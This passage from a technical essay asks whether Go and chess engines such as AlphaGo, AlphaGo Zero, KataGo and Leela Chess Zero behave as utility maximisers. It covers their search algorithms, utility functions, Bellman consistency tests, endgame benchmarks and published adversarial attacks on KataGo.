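Here p(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the move it played, and z is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if that player lost. Training therefore made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After a day of training, the self-play network beat the network it had started from in more than 80% of games. Without look-ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The training reading holds for this network, since each update pushes expected reward upwards. But the network outputs only a list of move probabilities, so we can't tell from its design whether it estimates outcomes internally.

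The value network does give such an estimate. It takes a position and returns a number v between −1 and 1, and training reduces the squared difference between v and the final result z. The team first trained it on the human games, and this squared difference averaged 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The network had memorised how particular games ended, which was possible because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. The team then had the program play more than 30 million new games and trained the network on one position from each. This made the error almost the same on training positions (0.226) and new ones (0.234). The self-play network had played both sides in the latter part of these games, so the value network estimates the result between two copies of that network, which may differ from the result under perfect play.

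In *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2020), the economist Mitsuru Igami points out that economists had been using similar procedures for decades. Igami compares the policy network to a method that V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993, which estimates from data how likely people are to choose each option in each situation. The value network corresponds to a later method that uses those probabilities to simulate future choices and estimate what a situation is worth. Economists then infer the payoffs that would make the observed choices sensible. DeepMind could skip that step because the rules of Go define the payoff.

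### From simulations to a move

To choose a move, AlphaGo runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move a in each position s of the tree, the program stores a prior probability P from the policy network, a count N of how many simulations have gone through the move, and the average result Q of those simulations. A simulation has four stages:

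1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum of Q and an exploration bonus, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion. Once the simulations have passed through a move often enough (the initial threshold was 40 times), the program adds the resulting position to the tree, and the policy network supplies priors for the moves from there.
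3. Evaluation. The program estimates the worth of the position it has reached by taking the average of the value network's output and the result of one fast game played out with the rollout policy.
4. Backup. The program adds this estimate to the running average Q of every move on the path and raises their counts by one.

The full score for selecting a move is:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a))

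The constant c, which the team set to 5, controls how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose a position has only two moves. Move A has a prior of 0.8, 80 visits and an average result of 0.10, while move B has a prior of 0.2, 20 visits and an average result of 0.20. The bonuses are 5 × 0.8 × 10/81 = 0.49 for A and 5 × 0.2 × 10/21 = 0.48 for B. Adding the average results gives scores of 0.59 for A and 0.68 for B, so the next simulation follows B. Each visit to B lowers its bonus. If the averages stayed the same, the next five simulations would follow B and the sixth would follow A.

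When the time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which may not be the move with the highest Q. A move that the search has tried only a few times can have a high average by luck, and Silver and colleagues preferred the count because outliers affect it less. In matches, the program kept searching if the most-visited move was not the one with the highest Q. It resigned when its best Q fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

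Q is an estimate of expected utility, where a win has utility 1 and a loss has utility −1. The program uses Q to direct its search and, through the search, to choose its move. We can therefore confirm from the algorithm that the mechanistic reading is true of the 2016 program as a whole. The program also contains the utility function that Yudkowsky described as "explicitly encoded", since it scores every fast game as +1 or −1 regardless of the margin.

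AlphaGo has no model of its particular opponent, such as Fan Hui or Lee Sedol. In its search tree, the same networks and selection rule choose the moves for both sides, with the sign of the result reversed on each turn. If a position is worth 0.6 to Black, the search records −0.6 for the White move that led to it. Q therefore in effect estimates how well a move would do against a copy of AlphaGo. Suppose a trap would catch 90% of human opponents but not a copy of AlphaGo. The trap gets a low Q, although a player maximising the chance of beating this particular human should set it.

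### AlphaGo Zero's single network

The program's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the separate networks with one network that takes a position and returns a list of move probabilities p and a value v. They also removed the fast games, so the program uses only v to evaluate a new position in the tree.

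Training starts from random weights. The program plays against itself, and runs a search of 1,600 simulations before each move. The search produces a list of probabilities π, based on how often the simulations tried each move. At the end of the game, the program stores every position along with its π and the final result z, and gradient descent then reduces the loss:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

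The first term penalises errors in predicting the result. If the player to move won and the network's value was 0.4, this term is 0.36. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. For example, if the search divided its visits 0.7 to 0.3 between two moves and the network gave each 0.5, the term is 0.69. It would fall to 0.61 if the network gave them 0.7 and 0.3. The third term keeps the weights θ from growing too large.

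The search usually finds stronger moves than the network does alone, so training the network to imitate the search makes it stronger, and a stronger network makes the next search better. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind later applied the same approach to chess, shogi and Go under the name AlphaZero.

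The utility function is harder to locate in AlphaGo Zero, which doesn't use the fast games. Suppose somebody reversed the rules after training, so that the player with fewer points won, and changed the scoring code to match. In the 2016 program, the fast games would immediately be scored under the new rule, but the value network would still give the old estimates, so the two halves of each evaluation would conflict. In AlphaGo Zero, the new rule would affect the search only where the tree reached the end of a game. The program would play the opening and middle game as before, because its preference for winning under the old rules is stored in the weights that produce v, and only more training would change them.

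### Where the Bellman equation appears

The 2016 paper uses the Bellman equation only to define the optimal values that the program approximates. Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaGo Zero applies the equation to its value estimates during training.

AlphaGo's training compares the network's value for each position with the final result of the game. A training method based on the equation would instead compare the value for one position with the value for the next and penalise any mismatch. The 2016 training set contained no successive positions, because each position came from a different game. If the value network's estimates for neighbouring positions agree, it is because both are close to the truth or because the network represents the positions similarly.

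The search combines the values of successive positions by averaging them. Suppose a move allows the opponent two replies, the first leaving the player with a 0.9 chance of winning and the second with a 0.3 chance. By the Bellman equation, the move is worth 0.3, because the opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the player. If the search has sent 25 simulations through the first reply and 75 through the second, its average is 0.45. If it has sent 5 through the first and 95 through the second, the average is 0.33. As the search runs more simulations, it concentrates on the better moves for each side, and the average approaches the value that the Bellman equation gives. Mathematicians have proved that some forms of Monte Carlo tree search converge to the optimal value if they run forever, but AlphaGo has only a few seconds or minutes to choose a move.

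The documentation for KataGo, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaZero, expresses this averaging as an equation between neighbouring positions. Let u(n) be the network's own estimate for position n, U(n) the search's estimate, and N(c) the number of visits to each next position c, with all the utilities seen from the same player's side. Then:

U(n) = [ u(n) + Σ N(c) · U(c) ] / [ 1 + Σ N(c) ], summed over the next positions c

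Apart from the network's own estimate, which is counted once, this is the averaging equation for the value of a policy, with the shares of visits as the policy. The search's estimates therefore always satisfy the consistency equation for a given policy, not the one that takes the maximum over moves.

KataGo also uses the remaining inconsistencies to correct its estimates. Since late 2020, it has compared the network's estimate for a position with the average from the search below it. If the network's estimate proves too high after a certain local pattern of moves, KataGo lowers its estimates for other positions in the tree where the same pattern has just occurred. This makes the estimates somewhat more consistent during play, but only within one search.

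Maximisation enters AlphaGo Zero's training indirectly. The search favours moves with higher values, the network learns to play those moves, and the value estimates then adjust to the results of the improved play. This cycle is known as policy iteration. In a small problem where every step is exact, it ends with values that satisfy the Bellman equation. In Go every step is approximate, so we would have to measure how closely the finished program's values satisfy the equation.

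### Why a maximiser needs a policy network

In 2023 a reader of the 2016 paper asked on an internet forum why adding the policy network makes AlphaGo so much stronger. To the reader, the value network looked like an estimator of expected utility, and the simulations worked out the consequences of possible actions, so together they seemed to form a utility maximiser. The policy network only predicts what a human would normally play.

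The effect is certainly large. Silver and colleagues removed parts of the program and measured the strength of what was left on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 230 points corresponds to winning 79% of games:

| Policy network | Value network | Fast games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| no | yes | no | 1655 |
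| no | no | yes | 1457 |
| yes, without any search | no | no | 1517 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, more than removing either the value network or the fast games. The version that searched without the policy network won only about half its games against the policy network playing alone, although its overall rating was much higher. It was also rated above Crazy Stone, which was the strongest of the other programs in the tournament and had a rating of 1929. The versions marked "no" still had some guidance, because they took their priors from a simple policy based on patterns of stones. The experiment therefore compares a good imitator with a poor one, and nobody tested a search that treated all moves alike.

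AlphaGo uses a policy network mostly because search takes time. With 250 legal moves, looking at every move and every reply takes 62,500 evaluations, and looking one move further takes over 15 million. A policy network that puts most of its probability on a handful of moves lets the program look much further ahead in the same five seconds. Another of the paper's experiments supports this explanation. The policy network that imitated human moves most accurately beat the one used in matches in 69% of games when both played without search. In the full program, it won only 5% of games, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, which left less time to search.

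Somebody in the forum discussion guessed that about forty times as much computing power would be enough to replace the policy network. The paper doesn't test this, but it reports that the full program gained 687 points when the team increased the number of search threads from 1 to 40. This suggests that the policy network adds more strength than a fortyfold increase in threads, though the comparison is rough because the number of graphics processors stayed the same.

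A move can also be worth examining without being likely to win. Suppose a kind of sacrifice fails nine times out of ten but wins the tenth time. A quick estimate of its value will be low, but a program that never examines such moves will miss the wins. This may be why the human-trained policy network worked better in the search than the self-play network, which was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans choose a varied range of promising moves, whereas training for wins concentrates on the single best one.

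The person who asked the question preferred another explanation, that the policy network limits the effect of the value network's mistakes. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a search for the highest value tends to pick moves that the value network overrates. Keeping to moves that humans would play reduces this problem. The explanation is plausible, but the ablations can't separate this effect from the time saved, because removing the policy network changes both.

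According to the paper, the policy network used in the search learned only from human moves, and the self-play network began as a copy of it. The question mistakenly assumed that the policy network had learned first from human games and then by imitating the self-play network. Another participant wrote that AlphaGo's policy network learns to predict how much the search will explore each move, which is true of AlphaGo Zero and KataGo but not of the 2016 program.

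In AlphaGo Zero, the policy imitates the program's own search instead of human players, so it stores the results of earlier attempts to maximise. Silver and colleagues found that the final network, playing its most probable move without any search, had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete program that beat Fan Hui. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the Elo formula held over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Much of the skill is therefore in the network, but AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play depends on looking ahead.

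### Search as penalised maximisation

We can say more exactly what a search that combines values with a policy is maximising. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, analysed the selection formula that AlphaGo's designers had made by hand. Let q be the list of values for the moves in a position, P the priors and y any way of dividing the visits between the moves. They showed that the actual division of visits closely follows the y that maximises:

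Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part is the expected value of a move drawn at random with the probabilities y. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log [P(a) / y(a)], which is zero when y equals P and grows as they move apart. The search therefore approximately maximises expected value minus a penalty for departing from the network's prior. The penalty weight λ depends on the number of simulations n and the number of legal moves m:

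λ = c · √n / (m + n)

For large n this is close to c/√n, so the penalty shrinks as the search continues.

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short way to see why the result holds. If we ignore the 1 in the denominator of the bonus, the selection score of a move is its value plus λ · P(a) / y(a), with c/√n for λ. This is also the rate at which the penalised total rises when the share of that move rises. Each simulation goes to the move with the highest score, so it raises the total as fast as a single visit can. At the maximum no transfer of visits between moves can help, so all the scores must equal some number α. Solving for the shares gives:

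y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is the number, higher than every value, that makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a position has three moves, to which the network gives priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the search gives values of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70. With a penalty weight λ of 0.5, α is about 1.044 and the shares are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, so the program would play the first move, which has the lowest value. With λ = 0.1, α is about 0.718 and the shares are 0.27, 0.18 and 0.55, so it would play the third. If c is 5, as in the 2016 program, these weights correspond to about 94 and 2,494 simulations, so cutting the penalty to a fifth takes roughly 25 times as much search.

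A pure maximiser would give every visit to the third move and get an expected value of 0.70. The priors alone give 0.535, and the two searches give 0.545 and 0.62. With little search, the program behaves mostly like its policy network, and it resembles a maximiser of its own value estimates only as the number of simulations grows. The example holds the values fixed. In a real search they change as the tree grows, but the balance between value and prior shifts in the same way.

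This form of penalty never rules a move out, because KL(P, y) becomes infinite if y gives no weight to a move with a positive prior. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that each pay +1 or −1, where the probability of +1 is 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other. The worse machine's share of the visits falls in proportion to 1/√n, but the search never abandons it. A very low prior can still keep the search from trying a good move for a long time. The KataGo documentation shows a position in which the network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008%. To find such moves, AlphaZero and KataGo mix random noise into the priors at the start of each search during training.

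If visit counts only approximate the penalised maximum, a program that computes the maximum exactly should play better, especially with few simulations. Grill and colleagues tested this on the Atari game Ms Pacman. With 5 simulations per step, the exact version scored much higher than the original. With 50, their scores were close, as the theory predicts. Frankston and Howard use the exact solution at every position in the tree, which lets them evaluate many positions at once. On Connect Four, Othello and Dots and Boxes, their networks matched the quality of networks trained with ordinary AlphaZero in about a third of the time.

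One of the paper's examples connects the penalty with the Bellman equation. A player can go left for a certain 1, or right to a second choice between −3 and 2. Under the Bellman equation, going right is worth 2. Averaging over the second choice with equal priors makes it worth −0.5, so the player would go left. With about a thousand simulations and the penalised maximum at both choices, going right is worth 1.98 and the player goes right 98% of the time. The penalised search is a softened version of the Bellman equation, and gets closer to it as λ shrinks.

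### MuZero and the learned model

Grill and colleagues ran their experiments on a small version of MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. MuZero uses the same kind of search as AlphaZero, but looks ahead with learned predictions instead of the rules of the game. One part of its network turns the current position into an internal list of numbers, another predicts the next list and the immediate reward for each possible action, and a third gives the priors and the value. This lets it play Atari games, where it has no simulator to search in and rewards arrive throughout the game. AlphaZero's search takes its utility from the true result when it reaches a finished game, whereas every reward and value in MuZero's search is a prediction, because the search has no rules for detecting that a game has finished. The true rewards affect MuZero only through training, and if its predictions are wrong,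 even a careful search will aim for an outcome that its actions don't produce.

### A utility function in code

KataGo goes further than AlphaGo in making its utility explicit. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines the quantity that its search tries to maximise as the sum of two terms. If x is the final lead in points, they are:

u_win(x) = 1 for a win and −1 for a loss

u_score(x) = k · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

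Here b is the width of the board, k sets how much the score matters (0.5 at first in the main training run, later 0.4), and x₀ is the lead the network predicts at the start of the search. The arctangent rises steeply near x₀ and flattens far from it, which encourages the program to gain points in simple and likely ways rather than gamble on a huge win. Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap.

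The term can change which move KataGo chooses. The earlier choice was between a 0.9 chance of winning by half a point and a 0.8 chance of winning by twenty, with losses by the same margins. On a full-sized board with k = 0.5 and x₀ = 0, a win by half a point has a total utility of 1.008 and a win by twenty has 1.258. The expected utilities are 0.81 and 0.75, so KataGo chooses the safer move, as AlphaGo would. But if the chance of the twenty-point win rises to 0.83, its expected utility is also 0.83, and KataGo gives up seven percentage points of winning probability for the larger margin. AlphaGo would never do this, because its utility function counts only the result.

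KataGo's utility function also changes during a game, because the program resets x₀ before each search. When it predicts an even game, a win by twenty points is worth 0.24 more than a win by one. When it predicts a win by sixty, the larger win is worth only 0.04 more, while the gap between a narrow win and a narrow loss is still about 2. Adding a constant or changing the unit cannot turn one function into the other, so although each search maximises an explicit utility, no single utility function over final scores applies throughout the game.

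KataGo's example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, has further settings of this kind. By default, KataGo resigns when its win/loss utility stays below −0.90 (a 5% chance of winning) for three turns in a row. In handicap games, a utility setting of 0.005 discourages it from playing the same standard sequence in every corner. In those games KataGo also stops assuming that its opponent is a copy of itself. It infers the difference in strength from the handicap and plays more safely or more aggressively to suit, which, according to the file, greatly improves its play with a handicap.

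KataGo's network predicts the winner and the score separately, and the search then combines them. A programmer could therefore raise k without retraining the network, and the search would give points more weight from the next move on. The mechanistic reading requires this kind of intervention. However, the priors would still reflect the old utility, and the penalty for departing from them would limit the effect on move choice until the search had run enough simulations.

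## Tests of whether Go and chess engines play like maximisers

If AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, it should give up points to make the win safer when it is ahead and take risks when it is behind, even if they lose points on average.

### Giving up points

Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) note in *Leela Zero Score* that AlphaGo and the programs derived from it play moves late in won games that reduce their lead, because they get the same reward for any win. To see what a different reward would do, the team retrained Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, to predict the final margin in points instead of the winner. They used a 9×9 board, which requires much less computation for training, and the program played about 1.4 million games against itself.

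The new player lost 14 of 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, although it held a clear lead in several. In balanced positions it often tried to increase the margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and it lost by overreaching. It also stopped improving early. It won 48% of games against a network rated about 3,000 Elo from SAI, a similar program trained on wins and losses, and 15.5% against another SAI network rated about 3,500.

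The change of reward therefore changed the style of play as the maximiser description predicts, but it does not fully explain the losses. Go involves no chance, so a player who always found the largest possible margin would win every position that can be won. A player who maximises points can lose a won game only by misjudging what will follow its moves. Pasqualini and colleagues also found that the program would not sacrifice a few stones for a better final result, as a good maximiser of points would.

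### Does prospect theory explain AlphaGo better?

Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *AlphaGo's Decision Making*, examined many of AlphaGo's games and found that its style depends on the score. When AlphaGo leads, it plays solid, safe moves. In close games it looks for creative moves that take the initiative, and when it has no other hope of winning, it plays all-or-nothing moves. They argue that prospect theory explains this pattern better than expected utility theory.

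Prospect theory, published by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. People therefore tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average, but prefer a gamble to a sure loss. They also give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and overweight small probabilities.

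But a player who only maximises the chance of winning will switch between caution and risk in the same way. Suppose the final margin after a move follows a bell curve. A player who is ahead can choose a safe move, with an average margin of 4 points and a standard deviation of 4, or a risky move, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 12. The safe move wins 84% of the time and the risky one 69%, so the player gives up two points on average to avoid the risk. If the player is behind, and the averages are −4 and −6 with the same standard deviations, the safe move wins 16% of the time and the risky one 31%, so the player gives up two points on average to take the risk. In an even game, the spread of results hardly matters, and the player should choose the move that gains the most on average.

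This pattern is consistent with expected utility theory, which allows a utility that depends only on who wins, as AlphaGo's does. The pattern would conflict with the theory if the outcomes were points and each extra point added less utility than the last, since such a player avoids risk whether ahead or behind.

If the only outcomes are a win and a loss, the two theories agree about every move. Under prospect theory, a move with winning probability p is worth:

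w(p) · v(win) + w(1 − p) · v(loss)

Here w is a weight that increases with probability, v(win) is positive and v(loss) is negative. A higher p increases the weight on the win and reduces the weight on the loss, so the total rises with p whatever the shape of w. Under both theories, the best move is therefore the one most likely to win, so AlphaGo's games cannot be evidence for one theory over the other. Its published design contains no reference point or distortion of probabilities, so maximising the chance of winning is the simpler explanation.

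KataGo is a better candidate for prospect theory. The score term in its utility has a reference point, the predicted lead, and resembles the curve that Kahneman and Tversky proposed. However, KataGo's curve is symmetrical, so it does not give losses extra weight.

### Checking an engine's evaluations against each other

Playing style is a weak test of maximisation, because many different programs could play safely when ahead. A stricter test, similar to Wentworth's consistency condition, compares an engine's evaluations of successive positions. If an engine's values satisfied the Bellman equation, playing its recommended move would leave the evaluation unchanged. If the evaluation changes, at least one of the two evaluations differs from the value under perfect play.

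Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran this test on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine built on AlphaZero's method. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. They took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games and let the engine search 400 nodes (positions in its search tree) for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play.

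They also ran three other checks. The evaluation should stay the same after a forced move, when the player has only one legal option. It should stay the same if the two players exchange positions. And in positions without pawns or castling, it should stay the same if the board is rotated or reflected. Few master games reach such positions, so the team generated 200,000 at random and recorded the largest difference among seven rotations and reflections. The table gives the share of positions in which the evaluation shifted by more than each amount:

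| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Players exchanged | 0.4% | 0.07% | under 0.01% |
| Board rotated or reflected | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.09% |

Small shifts in the engine's evaluation after a recommended move are expected, because the result is uncertain at first but the evaluation must reach −1, 0 or 1 by the end of the game. Fluri and colleagues put the unavoidable shift at about 1/N per move, where N is the total number of moves both players have left. For example, if an even game will end in a win or a loss after 100 more moves, the evaluation must change by at least 1 in total, or an average of 0.01 per move.

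Even good estimates can shift by more than this. An engine that can predict a rise in its evaluation should already have raised it. A well-calibrated evaluation therefore goes up and down unpredictably, and its squared shifts add up, on average, to the variance of the final result. In the example the variance is 1, so the typical shift is √(1/100) = 0.1. If nine in ten such games were drawn, the variance would be 0.1 and the typical shift about 0.03. Many of the shifts above 0.05 could therefore come from an engine that is uncertain but well calibrated.

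The largest shifts, which occurred in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%), are harder to dismiss. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate. Rotating the board is a cleaner test than playing a move because it leaves the game unchanged. The shifts in that test show that Leela's evaluation depends on features of the board unrelated to who is winning, although the random positions may have been unlike those in its training.

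Search accounts for most of the engine's consistency. When Leela evaluated only one node, its evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 after 53.9% of recommended moves and by more than 0.5 after 3.2%. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced the number of such shifts by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold, and the rate of shifts above 0.05 fell to 6.5%. The raw network therefore solves the Bellman equation rather poorly, and search brings its evaluations closer to a good solution.

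Fluri and colleagues also found inconsistencies in Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses a different search method. They gave it enough search to match Leela's strength. Its evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 after 25.6% of recommended moves when it used a small neural network to evaluate positions, and after 17.0% when it used an older evaluation function written by human experts. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win sooner. But the older version shows that an engine can be inconsistent without any neural network. Its programmers plainly meant it to win, but its formula for who is winning is only approximate.

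### Positions with known answers

An engine's values can be consistent and still wrong. Researchers can count an engine's mistakes directly in some endgames, because computers have worked out the result of perfect play. In chess, databases called tablebases give this result for every position with up to seven pieces.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with the three- and four-piece tablebases. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A winning move counted as correct however slow the win, which suits an engine rewarded only for the result. Across about 20.6 million four-piece positions, the strong network's top-ranked move was a mistake 47,581 times (0.23%). With 400 simulations of search, the engine made 714 mistakes in the four-piece positions, about one in 29,000, and none in the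 three-piece positions.

The researchers could follow the search as it made the remaining mistakes. In two positions, the search worked properly but was maximising faulty value estimates from the network. In the first, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network gave the drawing move the highest value, so the search kept returning to it and needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning move. In the second, the network's move probabilities slightly favoured the winning move, but its values favoured a drawing one. The engine chose the draw in searches of up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the win only after about 2,700.

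Stockfish's network makes stranger mistakes when it plays without search. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested positions in which White has a queen and a rook against a single pawn. In 87% of the won positions that Stockfish's network misplayed, White was attacking the pawn, a capture that human players rarely miss. Both Stockfish and Leela made far fewer mistakes in the four-piece endgames where the researchers added a 400-node search.

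Go has no tablebases, but mathematicians have designed endgame puzzles that split into independent areas, and a special program can solve these puzzles exactly. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo against this program. Starting from positions it could win with perfect play, KataGo won 90.8% of the games. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, give the result as 109 wins and 11 losses.

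Husna and Müller also tested whether KataGo found the move that gains the most locally. In many of their positions, only one move does this, although several win the game. On one set of 345 such positions, KataGo with a small search found a winning move every time, but the locally best move only 73.8% of the time. They suggest that it concentrates on finding any win. The maximiser description predicts this, at least if the small score term in KataGo's utility has little effect.

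More search did not reliably help in the puzzles. As the researchers increased the search from 100 to 102,400 visits per move, KataGo's success rate with its stronger network rose and then declined. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo switched between three losing moves and never settled on the winning one, even after more than 200,000 visits. It estimated its chance of winning at 30% to 34%, although the position was a certain win.

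### Misleading stones and trained opponents

Endgame tests use positions chosen in advance, but other researchers have searched for positions that make a particular engine fail. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two pointless stones to Go positions, inside territory a player had already secured. They kept only positions where, according to a stronger search, the extra stones barely changed the chance of winning.

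The team tested KataGo on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. When KataGo ran 50 simulations per move, they found a position in 68% of the games where the extra stones made it play a move that lowered its winning chance by at least 50 percentage points. In 58%, they found one where the extra stones made its estimate of that chance wrong by at least as much. Against the network without search, both rates were 100%. These rates do not mean that KataGo fails often, because a game counted as a success if it contained one such position, and the average game offered about 600,000 candidates. But the mistakes were basic enough that amateur players, shown the original move for comparison, recognised all of the raw network's sampled mistakes as losing moves, and 70% of those made with search.

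One cause is that the network's input includes the order of recent moves, and the network relies too much on the last one. A maximiser of wins should mostly ignore the order in which the stones were played. When the researchers averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the same moves, the share of games in which they could mislead it with a single stone fell from 84% to 58%.

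These positions did not arise in play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed that an opponent can cause a failure using only legal moves. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using AlphaZero's method with an important change. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

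The adversarial program wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without computer help. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

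KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries:

- Training on ring positions stopped the original adversary. But a new one, using a larger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits per move. Another adversary used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.
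- The team alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
- The team replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design that is less tied to local patterns on the board. An adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

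KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type of network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. The transformer also failed, which is evidence that the network design is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely explore such positions. In the forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, one reader wondered whether the newer attacks simply delay the collapse until it is further ahead than the engine can search. KataGo's developer replied that several of these attacks still rely on rings.

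These 2024 results appear to be the latest published win rates. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence that programs trained by AlphaZero's method are imperfect. It studies solvers that prove their answers, and reports no new defence against the attacks.

### Wrong estimates or a different goal?

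The engines may fail in all these cases because they aim to win but misjudge some positions. Any behaviour fits this explanation if we can assume whatever errors we like in their estimates. To test it, we need to observe the estimates separately from the choices, which is possible in an engine that reports its evaluations.

An engine that plays a losing move because it rates the move highly has misjudged the position. It isn't maximising its own estimate if, after a long search, it plays a move it correctly rates as losing when it rates another as winning. The records mostly show misjudgement. In the games that KataGo lost to the adversary, Wang and colleagues found that it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In the chess endgames and the unsolved Go puzzle, bad moves also came with bad estimates.

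The effect of search also favours this explanation. If an engine had a goal other than winning, more search should help it pursue that goal, so it should keep losing. Instead, more search nearly eliminated the mistakes in simple chess endgames and reduced the adversary's win rate against KataGo. The Go puzzles are an exception, but KataGo's evaluations of them stayed wrong however long it searched.

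When KataGo's network played without search, an earlier adversary won 99.9% of games against it by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. KataGo was using computer rules, which count all stones left on the board as alive. Human players would have removed the adversary's hopeless stones, and KataGo would have won. This failure is more ambiguous because the network passed as though human scoring applied, and one could describe it as pursuing a slightly different goal. Wang and colleagues stopped the attack with a rule that prevents KataGo from passing too early, but this did not show what goal the network had been pursuing.

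KataGo's estimates may also apply only to games against itself, since those are the games whose results it learns to predict. A copy of KataGo might never find the attack on the ring, so an estimate of 99% could be accurate for a game between two copies and badly wrong for a game against the adversary. Researchers could check by having KataGo play both sides from positions in the lost games. If the side with the ring usually won, the error would come from treating the adversary as another copy of KataGo. If that side usually lost, the estimates would be wrong even for games between copies.

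A more direct experiment would replace the network's value estimates with the true values in endgames whose results are known, and leave the rest of the program unchanged. An engine that maximises wins should then switch to a winning move, once it has searched enough to outweigh the network's initial move probabilities. If it kept choosing the losing move, bad estimates could not be the reason, and we should stop describing it as a maximiser of wins.

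The evidence so far supports the mechanistic reading of engines that search, even where their estimates are poor. The behavioural reading is less well supported because it must also predict an engine's choices in unfamiliar positions. In ordinary games, "it plays to win" is still the best short description of KataGo. But once a large ring appears, someone who knows that KataGo tends to treat rings as safe will predict its moves better than someone who assumes it will find a way to win. Yudkowsky's comparison of a strong engine to a time machine relied on humans being unable to tell in advance where the engine would go wrong, but they can now do this for positions with large rings.

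## The Bellman equation in training, and what a learned value stands for

Go engines keep their value estimates after training and use them at every move. Many other systems that learn from reward need such estimates only during training, and some never have them. How much of utility theory applies to a finished system therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

### Methods that act on learned values

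Q-learning comes closest to the LessWrong reader's picture of utilities that gradually become consistent. The program stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes this change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

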